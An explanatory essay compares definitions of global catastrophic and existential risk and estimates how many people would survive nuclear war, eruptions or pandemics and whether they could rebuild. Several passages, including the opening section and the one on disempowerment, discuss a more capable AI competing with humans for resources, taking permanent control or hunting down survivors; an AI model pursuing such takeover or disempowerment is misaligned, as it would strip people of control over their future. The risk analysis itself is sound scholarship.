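# Catastrophic and existential risk: how to tell them apart, and whether losing a contest for resources means extinction

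## What the terms mean and which definition to judge by

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the world, whether or not humanity could recover from it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Philosophers and risk analysts have used both terms since the 2000s, and American federal law has used them since 2022, but the definitions vary.

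A war that kills nine people in ten and stops industry is a global catastrophe. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors ever recover, and you can't tell that from the death toll the day after. If they get back to roughly today's knowledge and comfort in three hundred years, the war was not an existential catastrophe. If they never recover, and their descendants live by subsistence farming for some thousands of years until a drought or an eruption kills them all, it was one, even though hundreds of generations lived after it.

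The hardest threat to classify is a rival more capable than humans (in most of the literature, an advanced AI) that competes with people for land, energy and materials. Such a rival might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive and comfortable but with no say in anything important. Whether the second outcome is an existential catastrophe depends on the definition.

### Bostrom, Ćirković and Ord

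The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its technical sense. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks into six categories by how many people they threaten (one person, a region or group, or all of humankind) and whether the harm is endurable or terminal. People can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, while a terminal one kills them or cripples them permanently. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal car crash is a personal, terminal one. A national recession is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

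Bostrom's "endurable" category includes horrors such as a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He also did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential, though it might be terminal for the cities attacked.

Eleven years later he changed the wording. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, required the extinction to be premature. A humanity that realises a good part of its possibilities and dies with the last usable energy in the universe has suffered no catastrophe at all; he called that end an existential success. He also specified that the potential at stake is potential for "desirable future development", which brings a value judgement into the definition. The 2013 paper gives four ways to fail, all measured against "technological maturity", the state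 in which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as physics allows:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives and never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, levels off, or collapses and recovers without end.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of its value and that nobody can put right.
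- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity in good order and later ruins its prospects.

Between those two papers, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), in which they applied the broader term "global catastrophic risk" loosely to any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. In a review of the book, Baum (2009) gave their rough markers as 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people falls well short, and the editors deliberately left the range between 10,000 and 10 million deaths vague. By these markers the 1918 influenza and both world wars were global catastrophes, though they scarcely show on a graph of world population.

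Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gives the shortest definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has compared the definitions, quotes his explanation that the destruction may be complete or nearly complete, with some remote chance of recovery. He leaves the threshold vague, so long as "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". His definition also covers undramatic catastrophes, such as a world permanently giving up all further technical progress. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may harm the child for life. For slow disasters such as climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst of the harm.

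### Potential or expected value

These definitions of existential catastrophe depend on humanity's "potential", which is hard to measure. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) illustrate the problem in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* with two imagined dictatorships. In the first, a totalitarian regime takes over the whole Earth and its surveillance makes revolt impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano stops farming for decades and everybody dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though the worst of the damage came with the regime. Bostrom's definition correctly places the catastrophe at the takeover. In the second case, the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that humanity has permanently lost its potential, since nearly all of it is gone, but it is odd to call the loss permanent if people do later escape.

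To avoid this problem, they defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Under this definition, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, and if the chance of escape later disappears, that counts as a second one.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the fullest comparison of the options. It tests several readings of "potential", and the one that survives is expected value, which makes the two definitions equivalent. If potential instead means the value of the best future still possible, hardly anything reduces it, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Greaves's test case is a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow. The best future is still open, so on this reading humanity has lost nothing,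 which is absurd. Another reading is that potential means what humanity could expect if it took the best possible course from now on. That rules out the danger by assumption, since a permanent dictatorship is a disaster precisely because people will not take the best course.

In symbols, let E(now) be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if some event C happens, and E(X) its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. C is an existential catastrophe when

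E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

where α is a large fraction. Greaves mentions 90% and thinks 50% reasonable too. Some invented figures make it concrete. Set E(now) at 100 and E(X) at 0. Say that life under the dictatorship for ever is worth 5, and that an escape would restore the full 100. With a 1% chance of escape, E(C) is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. The loss is 94, which passes either threshold. Now take a war that kills most people but leaves the survivors a 95% chance of full recovery, and count failure to recover as worth nothing. E(C) is 95 and the loss is 5. That war is a global catastrophe and nowhere near an existential one.

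In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over and people organise resistance, hoping to win. Only the inner circle knows that its technology has made the regime permanent. If the public then discovers the truth, expectations for the future crash, but the takeover did the damage, not the discovery. So Greaves does not simply update on the news. She asks what the future would be like if people made the discovery, holding fixed everything that the discovery does not cause, which philosophers call counterfactual imaging. For classifying threats, this means that the loss dates from when recovery became impossible, whether or not anyone noticed.

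One could drop "expected" and judge an event by what actually follows. Greaves considers this a reasonable alternative but notes two awkward results. Nobody living through a takeover could be sure it was an existential catastrophe, since the regime might yet fall. Helping a stranger across the road would also count as one if it led to a tyranny through a chain of accidents over a century. She prefers the expected-value definition with the word "permanent" added. That word excludes a bizarre case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people who leave no descendants, after which life returns to normal.

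Her version is the best of these for judging real threats, because people can only have evidence that a loss is permanent, and a definition that required certainty would never apply in time to be useful. Its drawback is that two assessors with different evidence, or different views of what makes a future good, can classify the same event differently. Some critics go further and hold that recoverability is always a matter of degree. The short form, a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, is good enough for ordinary use as long as a slim chance of recovery does not count as preserved potential.

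### What the law calls catastrophic

In the United States, Congress defined "existential" more narrowly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events bad enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) used both terms the same way in the assessment that the research institute RAND produced under the Act. Under American federal law, a permanent world dictatorship is therefore not an existential risk, though it could be a global catastrophic one.

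The statute also defines a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", more broadly than the name suggests. The definition covers threats that may lead to the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or to significant harm to human civilisation, and it does not mention extinction. Under this wording, an official could use "existential threat" to mean the loss of a power grid. An earlier Senate version covered significant harm to civilisation or its destruction "at the global scale", or human extinction.

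State laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use "catastrophic" and similar terms for far smaller events. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than one billion dollars of property damage. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as 100 people killed or seriously injured or one billion dollars of damage, though later amendments brought the act closer to California's. Bostrom and Ćirković's figure of 10 million people is 200,000 times California's 50. A low threshold is fine in a law that governs what companies must disclose and report, but whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk" in California's sense has almost no bearing on whether humanity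 survives.

### Extinction, disempowerment and successors

"Extinction" is best used to mean the death of every human being, leaving no descendants. Most extinctions that people worry about would also be existential catastrophes, but either could happen without the other.

Disempowerment, in which humans remain alive but permanently lose control over their future, is the clearest case of an existential catastrophe without extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats it as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse. People might stay numerous and prosperous while handing over one decision after another to automated systems, each time for good reasons, until no institution could take the decisions back. On this account, the loss of control must be permanent, with no realistic means of reversing it, so delegation alone or a temporary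 loss of control does not count as disempowerment.

Even then, calling disempowerment existential requires an argument that most of humanity's potential has been lost. A person who thinks self-government is a large part of what makes a human future worth having will accept that immediately. On an expected-value definition, it depends on what the new rulers do. If they gave people long and excellent lives forever, the loss of control might destroy little of that potential. If they kept a few million people in a reserve and put the rest of the world to worthless uses, nearly all of it would be lost. Disempowerment belongs in the existential class because nobody has good reason to count on being treated well, and people without power could not correct the bad outcome.

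Successors to humanity raise the opposite case. Bostrom's definition covers "Earth-originating intelligent life", and in the 2013 paper he says he chose this over *Homo sapiens* because the biological species may not coincide with what is valuable. If people evolved or altered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with people of today, that need not be a catastrophe. He classes a future in which machines without consciousness replace humans as a flawed realisation, rich and capable but with nobody there to enjoy it. This implies that replacement by conscious machines with good lives might not be a catastrophe. Greaves argues more explicitly that humans are special from an impartial point of view because they have both intelligence and sentience, so a replacement that had both need not be a catastrophe in that sense. She would even allow for non-sentient machines that went on to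 create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

Under Bostrom's wording, every human being could die without an existential catastrophe having occurred. Many readers will find this monstrous, but the definition concerns what becomes of the long-term future, and the violent death of eight billion people would be an atrocity whatever came after it. Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential on the stated assumption that humanity's prospects would vanish with the species. They add that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects must say what counts as continuity. It is sensible to treat the death of all humans as extinction, and as existential by default, and to require anyone who claims that worthy successors would make up for it to prove that the successors are worthy. That will be hard to prove because there is no agreed test for consciousness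 in a machine.

### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for why it matters so much whether anyone survives comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose 1984 thought experiment Bostrom quotes in the 2013 paper. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

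With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and the 100% war kills another 80 million. If we count only these deaths, the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as large as the step from there to the 100% war. Parfit's answer depends on also counting the people who would otherwise live later. Bostrom cautiously estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there could be 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives of normal length. Killing the last 1% would prevent all of those lives. Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk of such a loss by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives.

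The comparison holds only if the surviving 1% rebuild. If they do not, the first of the two wars described at the start becomes the second, and much of the difference between Parfit's outcomes disappears.

Some people object that none of this is needed, because killing eight billion people is about as bad as anything could be, and the deaths of those now alive justify every reasonable effort to prevent it. They consider the interests of unborn generations a less certain reason. Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction would be on "person-affecting" views, which tie the badness of an outcome to its effects on particular people. Greaves also notes that a few writers think extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals.

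Present deaths are reason enough to act, but they are a poor guide to which of two dangers deserves more effort. Suppose one measure would cut the chance of the 99% war by two percentage points, and another, at the same cost, would cut the chance of extinction by one. The first would prevent more expected present deaths, about 158 million against 80 million. But if future lives count and the surviving 1% would have rebuilt, the second is better by a factor of several hundred thousand. Counting only present deaths also gives no weight to a permanent takeover that kills no one.

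Bostrom collects several reasons to think extinction especially bad that don't depend on adding up future lives. The philosopher Robert Adams regarded humanity's future as a vast shared project to which people now alive owe some loyalty. Extinction would end that project, while a recoverable war would interrupt it. People may also have a duty to look after what their ancestors handed down, and many have strong preferences about what happens after they die. None of these reasons yields a figure like 10^16, so someone who relies on them may see a much smaller difference than Parfit did between extinction and a war that kills 99% of people, while still judging extinction worse.

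### Five outcomes under four definitions

We can use these five outcomes to tell apart the four definitions in the table below, but not extinction with nothing to follow it, which satisfies all four.

| Outcome | Global catastrophe (10 million deaths or $10 trillion) | Existential in US federal law (human extinction) | Existential by lost potential (Bostrom, 2013) | Existential by lost expected value (Greaves) |
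|---|---|---|---|---|
| War kills 90%; survivors rebuild in 300 years | Yes | No | No | No, if recovery was likely from the start |
| War kills 90%; survivors never rebuild | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if recovery was unlikely from the start |
| Machines take control for ever without bloodshed and waste most of the future | Not by deaths; perhaps by money | No | Yes | Yes |
| World dictatorship takes over without bloodshed; 1% chance of overthrow | Not by deaths; perhaps by money | No | Unclear | Yes |
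| Everyone dies; conscious machines live on and flourish | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No, if their future is about as good |

Unlike the other columns, the last one depends on what people had reason to expect. If the survivors in the first row had recovered against long odds, the war would have been an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition. The recovery would have been what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, a correspondingly large gain in expected value.

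The second and fifth rows matter most for anyone reading an argument about extinction, because American law and the two philosophical definitions give opposite answers in both. An author who has not chosen between the legal and philosophical definitions can argue for either answer.

### Changing the definition halfway

The usual mistake is to establish a claim under one definition and draw the conclusion under another. For example, an analyst shows that an engineered pandemic could well kill a hundred million people, and calls this an existential threat, as the loosest of the statutory terms permits. The analyst then cites Bostrom's estimate that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of at least 10^16 lives, and concludes that pandemics deserve nearly the whole budget. But the evidence was about a disaster with some eight billion survivors, and the analyst has given no reason to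 think they would fail to recover. This gap is easy to miss because the analyst uses "existential" for both kinds of disaster.

This mistake is easy to make because the literature uses the terms loosely. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), observes that many writers use the term for extinction alone, and cites the website of a Cambridge research centre devoted to the subject. Confusing a risk, which is a possibility, with a catastrophe, which is the event, also makes a probability estimate useless. Convergence Analysis found a paper on biosecurity whose model gives certain pandemics a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Later reviewers could not be sure whether this meant the chance of extinction or of a mere risk of extinction.

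Arguments about AI tend to move from the claim that machines will outcompete people to the claims that they will take power, that this will be an existential catastrophe, and that everyone will die. Each step needs its own support. Even if the earlier claims are true, extinction does not follow, because a permanent loss of power is enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Sceptics make the same error in reverse. They argue, perhaps rightly, that no machine would bother to hunt down the last people on remote islands, and infer that AI poses no existential risk. Their argument is a reason to doubt extinction, but it doesn't address whether people could permanently lose power.

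A reader can catch most of these mistakes by replacing each use of "existential" and "catastrophic" with its full definition and checking whether the argument still holds.

### The questions to ask of any threat

1. Would the harm reach people across the world? If not, it is neither kind of risk, whatever a statute may call it.
2. Would anyone survive, and roughly how many?
3. If nobody would, is there a serious case that successors would carry on what was valuable? Without one, the outcome is an existential catastrophe as well as extinction.
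4. If people would survive, could they rebuild what they had lost?
5. Would they still control their own future? This needs asking even when nobody has died.
6. If they could not rebuild, or had lost control, what would make that permanent?
7. Where the threat is a more capable rival, would it want the things that humans cannot live without, and would it have any reason to leave them enough?

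## Estimating how many people would survive

To kill every human being, a disaster has to get through three stages. It must start, it must grow into a worldwide catastrophe, and it must then reach the last survivors. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), match a defence to each stage. People can prevent the disaster, they can respond before it spreads, and if both fail, some of them may be resilient enough to live through it. The chance of extinction over a given period is then a product:

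p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends the species. If, for illustration, c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 1%, the threat has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. Halving any one of c, g and e also halves the chance of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise putting effort into whichever is easiest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and hard to change, so the remaining options are to deflect the asteroid beforehand or secure food for afterwards.

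Their e also covers slower extinction, in which survivors lose their habitat or an ability they need and their descendants die out generations later. Counting the people alive a year or two after the disaster helps estimate only the direct part of e.

### Why the last survivors are hard to reach

The last stage, in which a global disaster kills everyone who is left, is usually the least likely. People live in nearly every climate, and some go months without outside contact or have years of food stored. People still alive after a disaster has spread worldwide are likely to be hard for it to kill. Many hazards also weaken as people die. An epidemic has fewer people left to infect, and each death in a famine leaves more food for the rest.

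Suppose that 100 isolated groups remain and that each has a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. But their fates are never fully independent. If there is a 1% chance that conditions are fatal everywhere, the chance of extinction is at least 1%, however many groups there are. An assessor therefore learns more by asking what could kill all the groups at once than by counting them.

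Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways for that to happen. The hazard may be present everywhere people could live, like a burst of gamma rays from space. People may carry it with them, like a disease, though it would still have to reach submarine crews, shelters and isolated peoples. Or a human group or a machine may be trying to reach everyone, which they call "agency risk". This third case is an exception to the reasoning above, because a deliberate killer can anticipate where people will hide and keep looking for them.

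### Nuclear war and famine

The bombs in a large nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, but the greater danger to the rest of the world is hunger. Burning cities would send up soot. If it reached the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out, it would stay there for years, blocking sunlight, cooling the land and ruining harvests in countries that had taken no part in the war.

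*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a Cambridge review of what could kill everyone, cites the famine model of Xia and colleagues (2022) for the higher death estimates. The modellers put six different amounts of soot into a climate simulation, used the resulting weather in crop and fishery models, and worked out how many calories each country would have left. They assumed that people eat all stored food in the first year and that countries stop trading food. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and gives the others nothing. The table shows how many would starve if half the grain now fed to livestock went to people instead. The percentages are shares of the 2010 population of the countries covered, which was 6.7 billion.

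| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Starved by the end of year 2 | Share starved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

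The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the 250-weapon rows differ in the power of the bombs. The last row is a war that hits the United States, Russia, China and several American allies. That war leaves 1.36 billion people with enough to eat, or about 1 billion after subtracting everyone killed directly, though that subtraction counts some deaths twice. In most countries, less than a quarter of the population would survive. Australia would do far better because its simulated wheat harvest holds up in the cold. New Zealand would also suffer less than most, although both countries could expect refugees.

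These death tolls depend heavily on how people behave, not only on the amount of soot. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people would starve if trade stopped and half the animal feed still went to animals. The same harvest would feed everyone if people ate all the feed grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, though that much cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war.

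The count also stops after the second year. In the worst case, crop production is lowest in the third and fourth years, when it is down by about 90%, so the survivors would face still poorer harvests. The model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts and radioactive contamination, all of which would reduce the number of survivors. It also leaves out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little light, such as mushrooms, which would increase it. Any of these could change the total a great deal. But even if 99% of the 1.36 billion later died, more than 13 million people would still be alive.

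### How much soot would rise

Reisner and colleagues (2019), whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites for the opposing view, predicted that a nuclear war would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder consequences. The famine model starts from an assumed amount of soot, so if Reisner's team is right, its death tolls could be far too high even if its later steps are sound.

Forest fires provide a partial check on the famine modellers' simulations. Smoke from the Canadian fires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 rose high into the stratosphere as sunlight warmed it, travelled round the world and lasted for months. The modellers took this as support for their simulations, and it is good evidence that smoke can rise in this way. But we can infer little from these fires about how much soot burning cities would send up, because the fires put up at most 0.02 million tonnes, 250 times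 less than the smallest scenario in the table, and forest fires are a poor guide to how a modern city would burn.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, does not settle the dispute. Its committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the death toll of any war. It found that researchers know too little about how much material in a city would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would remove. It also held that uncertainty grows with each step from detonation to hunger. Radioactive fallout was outside the committee's remit.

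The National Academies committee gave researchers better starting points. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's arsenals. Some assumed that a country would fire everything it has, but the committee considers about half more likely. Its largest baseline war uses 2,000 warheads, though it says the real number could be higher or lower. The worst case in the famine model uses more than twice as many warheads as that baseline.

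The dispute matters little for telling a global catastrophe from extinction, because neither side's estimate of deaths comes close to the whole population. The bombs themselves might cause most of the deaths if the sceptics are right, while billions more people would starve if the famine modellers are right. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, although it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with any later threat.

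### Supervolcanoes and pandemics

A very large volcanic eruption would also dim the sun, with sulphate particles instead of soot. The usual benchmark is Toba, in Indonesia, which erupted about 74,000 years ago. Estimates of how often eruptions of that size occur range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, reports that RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government looked 30 years ahead. Over that period, these frequencies imply a chance of between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200,000 of another eruption the size of Toba. That figure combines c and g, since such an eruption would affect the whole world before anyone could respond. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone, so the chance of extinction must be much smaller.

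The long survival of the human genus also limits how high the risk of extinction from natural threats is likely to be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on that record, that puts the chance of natural extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 29,000 over 30 years. Baum objects that early humans did not depend on the fragile systems of modern civilisation. His objection is stronger against applying the figure to the collapse of civilisation than to extinction, because some people still live without most of those systems.

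The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. That is about the worst known death rate from disease on a continental scale, and the survivors have millions of descendants. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work showing how a natural disease could do both.

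Engineered diseases are harder to judge because there is no past record to estimate from. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call extinction from one extremely unlikely but don't rule it out. Ord's estimate for this century is higher, at 1 in 30, perhaps partly because it covers existential catastrophe and not extinction alone. In 2024, a group of biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life. They feared that such bacteria could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment without human carriers. If so, isolation would protect people much less than it does in an ordinary epidemic.

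Different hazards would also spare different places. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on what helps a region withstand nuclear war, eruptions, pandemics and the loss of electricity or other infrastructure. They found no place resilient to all these hazards. Australia did best across the widest range of them, though it too would need trade. However, their comparison of countries rests partly on how often the literature mentions each one. A second disaster soon after the first could therefore strike the places where people had survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh still calls extinction "a very high bar", even for several of these threats together.

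### The smallest population that can last

Even if some people survive a catastrophe, there may be too few of them for the population to last. Biologists define a "minimum viable population" as the smallest population with a good chance of lasting a long time, and one common standard is a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A very small group can die out through bad luck, such as a storm, a failed harvest or a generation with hardly any girls. It also loses genetic variety, and as more couples are related to each other, more children inherit disorders.

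In the standard model, a population loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its genetic variety in each generation, where N is its effective size. This is the number of breeding adults in an idealised population that would lose variety at the same rate, and the real head count is usually several times larger. A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1% a generation, or nearly 10% over ten generations, while one with an effective size of 500 loses 1% over ten generations. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed, as rules of thumb, an effective size of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep enough variety to adapt in the long run. Richard Frankham and colleagues argued in 2014 for doubling both numbers.

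Estimates that also allow for bad luck are higher. In 2007, Lochran Traill and colleagues collected figures for about 200 species and found a median of roughly 4,000 individuals. The best-known estimates for humans come from people planning voyages to other stars. In 2002, John Moore thought about 160 people would be enough for a 200-year voyage, but in 2014 Cameron Smith called a few hundred far too low and recommended between 14,000 and 44,000. Survivors on Earth would have a large advantage over a ship's crew because their numbers could grow, and a group that doubles every generation soon stops losing much genetic variety.

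Human DNA may also contain evidence of how small a population has become and still recovered. Some researchers once thought that the Toba eruption had nearly wiped humans out, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that more recent evidence makes this unlikely. Hu and colleagues (2023) inferred a much older bottleneck, a period when a population shrinks to a small number of breeders. They estimate that the ancestors of everyone now alive numbered only about 1,280 breeding adults for more than 100,000 years, beginning about 930,000 years ago. Other geneticists have since argued that the bottleneck is an artefact of the statistical method. If the bottleneck did happen, it would show that a population with about a thousand breeding adults can last far longer than recorded history. It would not show that such populations usually last that long, because those that died out left no descendants whose DNA could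 be studied.

### What remains of eight billion

The table applies three death rates to a population of 8 billion. The last two columns give the radius of a circle that would contain 500 or 4,000 people if all the survivors were spread evenly over the 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica.

| Share killed | Survivors | Left in a city of 10 million | Radius to find 500 people | Radius to find 4,000 people |
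|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | 1 million | 5 km | 15 km |
| 99% | 80 million | 100,000 | 16 km | 46 km |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 1,000 | 164 km | 464 km |

Even in the last row, the survivors number 200 times the median for animal species and 18 times Smith's highest figure for humans. If 90% or 99% of people died, ordinary towns and districts would still have more people than most of these minimums, without anyone having to move.

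After 99.99% of people have died, the total number of survivors is still ample, but a single group may be too small. A town of 50,000 would have five people left. If the survivors gathered into communities of 200, there would be 4,000 of them, each short of Franklin's 500. Communities whose members have children with one another count as one population for genetic purposes, so the survivors wouldn't all have to live together, but they would have to find each other across long distances.

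The survivors' prospects depend as much on how the others died as on how many died. A famine tends to leave survivors together, in the places that can still grow food. A disease that killed 9,999 in every 10,000 people at random would leave them scattered, many with no other living person nearby. The scattered survivors could be just as numerous and still be much more likely to dwindle. Some of their communities would probably fail, but the species would die out only if all of them did.

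### Reading "nearly everyone" as "everyone"

A nuclear war that could kill five billion people, with most countries losing over three quarters of their population, would not end humanity, because about a billion people would survive in the same source's estimate. Such losses are easy to mistake for extinction because 99.99% sounds almost the same as 100%. The difference is clearer when deaths are counted in steps, each of which kills nine tenths of the people left. Killing 99% of people takes two steps, and killing 99.99% takes four. Getting from 8 billion people down to one takes almost ten, and the later steps have to reach people who have already escaped the earlier ones.

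A related mistake is to treat the share of people killed as the chance that everyone dies. A war that would kill 80% of humanity could still have a chance of causing extinction, e, well below 1%. Published estimates of the chance of global catastrophe are likewise not estimates of the chance of extinction. Jehn and colleagues note that researchers most often use "global catastrophe" to mean the death of at least 10% of the world's population within months or years.

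Evidence that a few hundred thousand people would live through a disaster rules out only extinction, and leaves open whether they would ever rebuild.

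## Judging whether survivors could rebuild

Rebuilding can mean farming again, running factories again, or regaining everything that people know and can do today. The evidence that survivors could rebuild is good for farming, weaker for industry, and very weak for anything beyond that. A collapse would still be an existential catastrophe if survivors never recovered more than farming.

*Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people's views on the odds of recovery seem to influence where large amounts of money and talent go. Those who think recovery is likely tend to prioritize the risks of extinction or permanent dystopia, while those who doubt it want more work on preventing collapse.

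### Getting through the first generation

In *What Is the Likelihood That Civilizational Collapse Would Directly Lead to Human Extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez defines collapse as nearly all the world's systems for food, water, power, transport and government failing at once for more than six months. She judges extinction within a generation "exceedingly unlikely" after a catastrophe that kills 50% of people and damages nothing else. She judges it "very unlikely" after one that kills 90%, wrecks infrastructure and chills the climate, as a nuclear war might, and "fairly unlikely" after one that kills 99.99%. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

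Rodriguez's optimism rests largely on a "grace period" in which people live on what remains in shops and warehouses while they learn to feed themselves. By her very rough estimate, those stocks would last billions of people only several months to a year, and she expects violent competition over them. A much smaller population could live on them for up to a decade. Many people would also have little to learn, since between one and two billion already live by subsistence farming. Even if half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, more than 50 million farmers would remain. Far more people could live if farming survived, since she cites estimates that the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers but perhaps as many as 3 billion subsistence farmers.

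This analysis covers one generation and leaves out a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation. Rodriguez examined stagnation in a separate draft, which she wrote in 2019 and 2020. When she posted it more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong, but it is still one of the most detailed attempts to analyze the problem.

### Books, seeds and scrap metal

The survivors would start with much that the first farmers lacked. In the draft, Rodriguez relies heavily on *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's book about restarting civilisation. Seed vaults across the world hold the main crops. Wood ash supplies potassium, manure supplies nitrogen and crushed bones supply some phosphorus. With these, crop rotation and simple machinery, one farm worker could feed five other people, roughly what British farmers managed after their agricultural revolution. Survivors could salvage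 smelted metal from cities. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and others have since done the same. The first precise metal screw took 200 to 300 years to perfect, but survivors who found one in a ruined workshop could use it to cut more.

People need more than old objects to learn how to make them, though. Builders could see the Pantheon and the Colosseum, yet for the most part they could not make concrete again until 1824. The people of the Torres Islands, in Vanuatu, forgot for generations how to build seaworthy canoes and could not leave.

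Rodriguez answers that today's survivors would have books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and about 80,000 of them are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. She repeats a story from Ord's *The Precipice*. James Conant, the president of Harvard, saw the first atomic test, and after the war he asked the university's librarian about microfilming the record of civilisation and burying copies around the country. The librarian drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped it, partly because they feared causing a panic and partly because they thought libraries in university towns would survive anyway.

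Several parties of European explorers starved in places where local people ate well, because the explorers did not know what the locals knew. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found almost all the facts that would have saved them. The information therefore exists in print, but hungry people might not be able to act on it in time. Much of medicine and engineering is also skill that people learn by working beside someone who has it.

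Small groups also tend to lose skills. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, but in a large population a few end up better, which makes up for the loss. A band of several hundred may have no such pupils for generations. So 800,000 people who trade and travel could keep far more knowledge than the same number scattered in groups that never meet.

### Farming began many times, industry once

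People in several parts of the world took up farming independently within about 5,000 years, after the last ice age gave way to a warmer and steadier climate. That is strong evidence that farming does not depend on a lucky accident, at least while the climate stays suitable. States with cities and writing also arose independently more than once.

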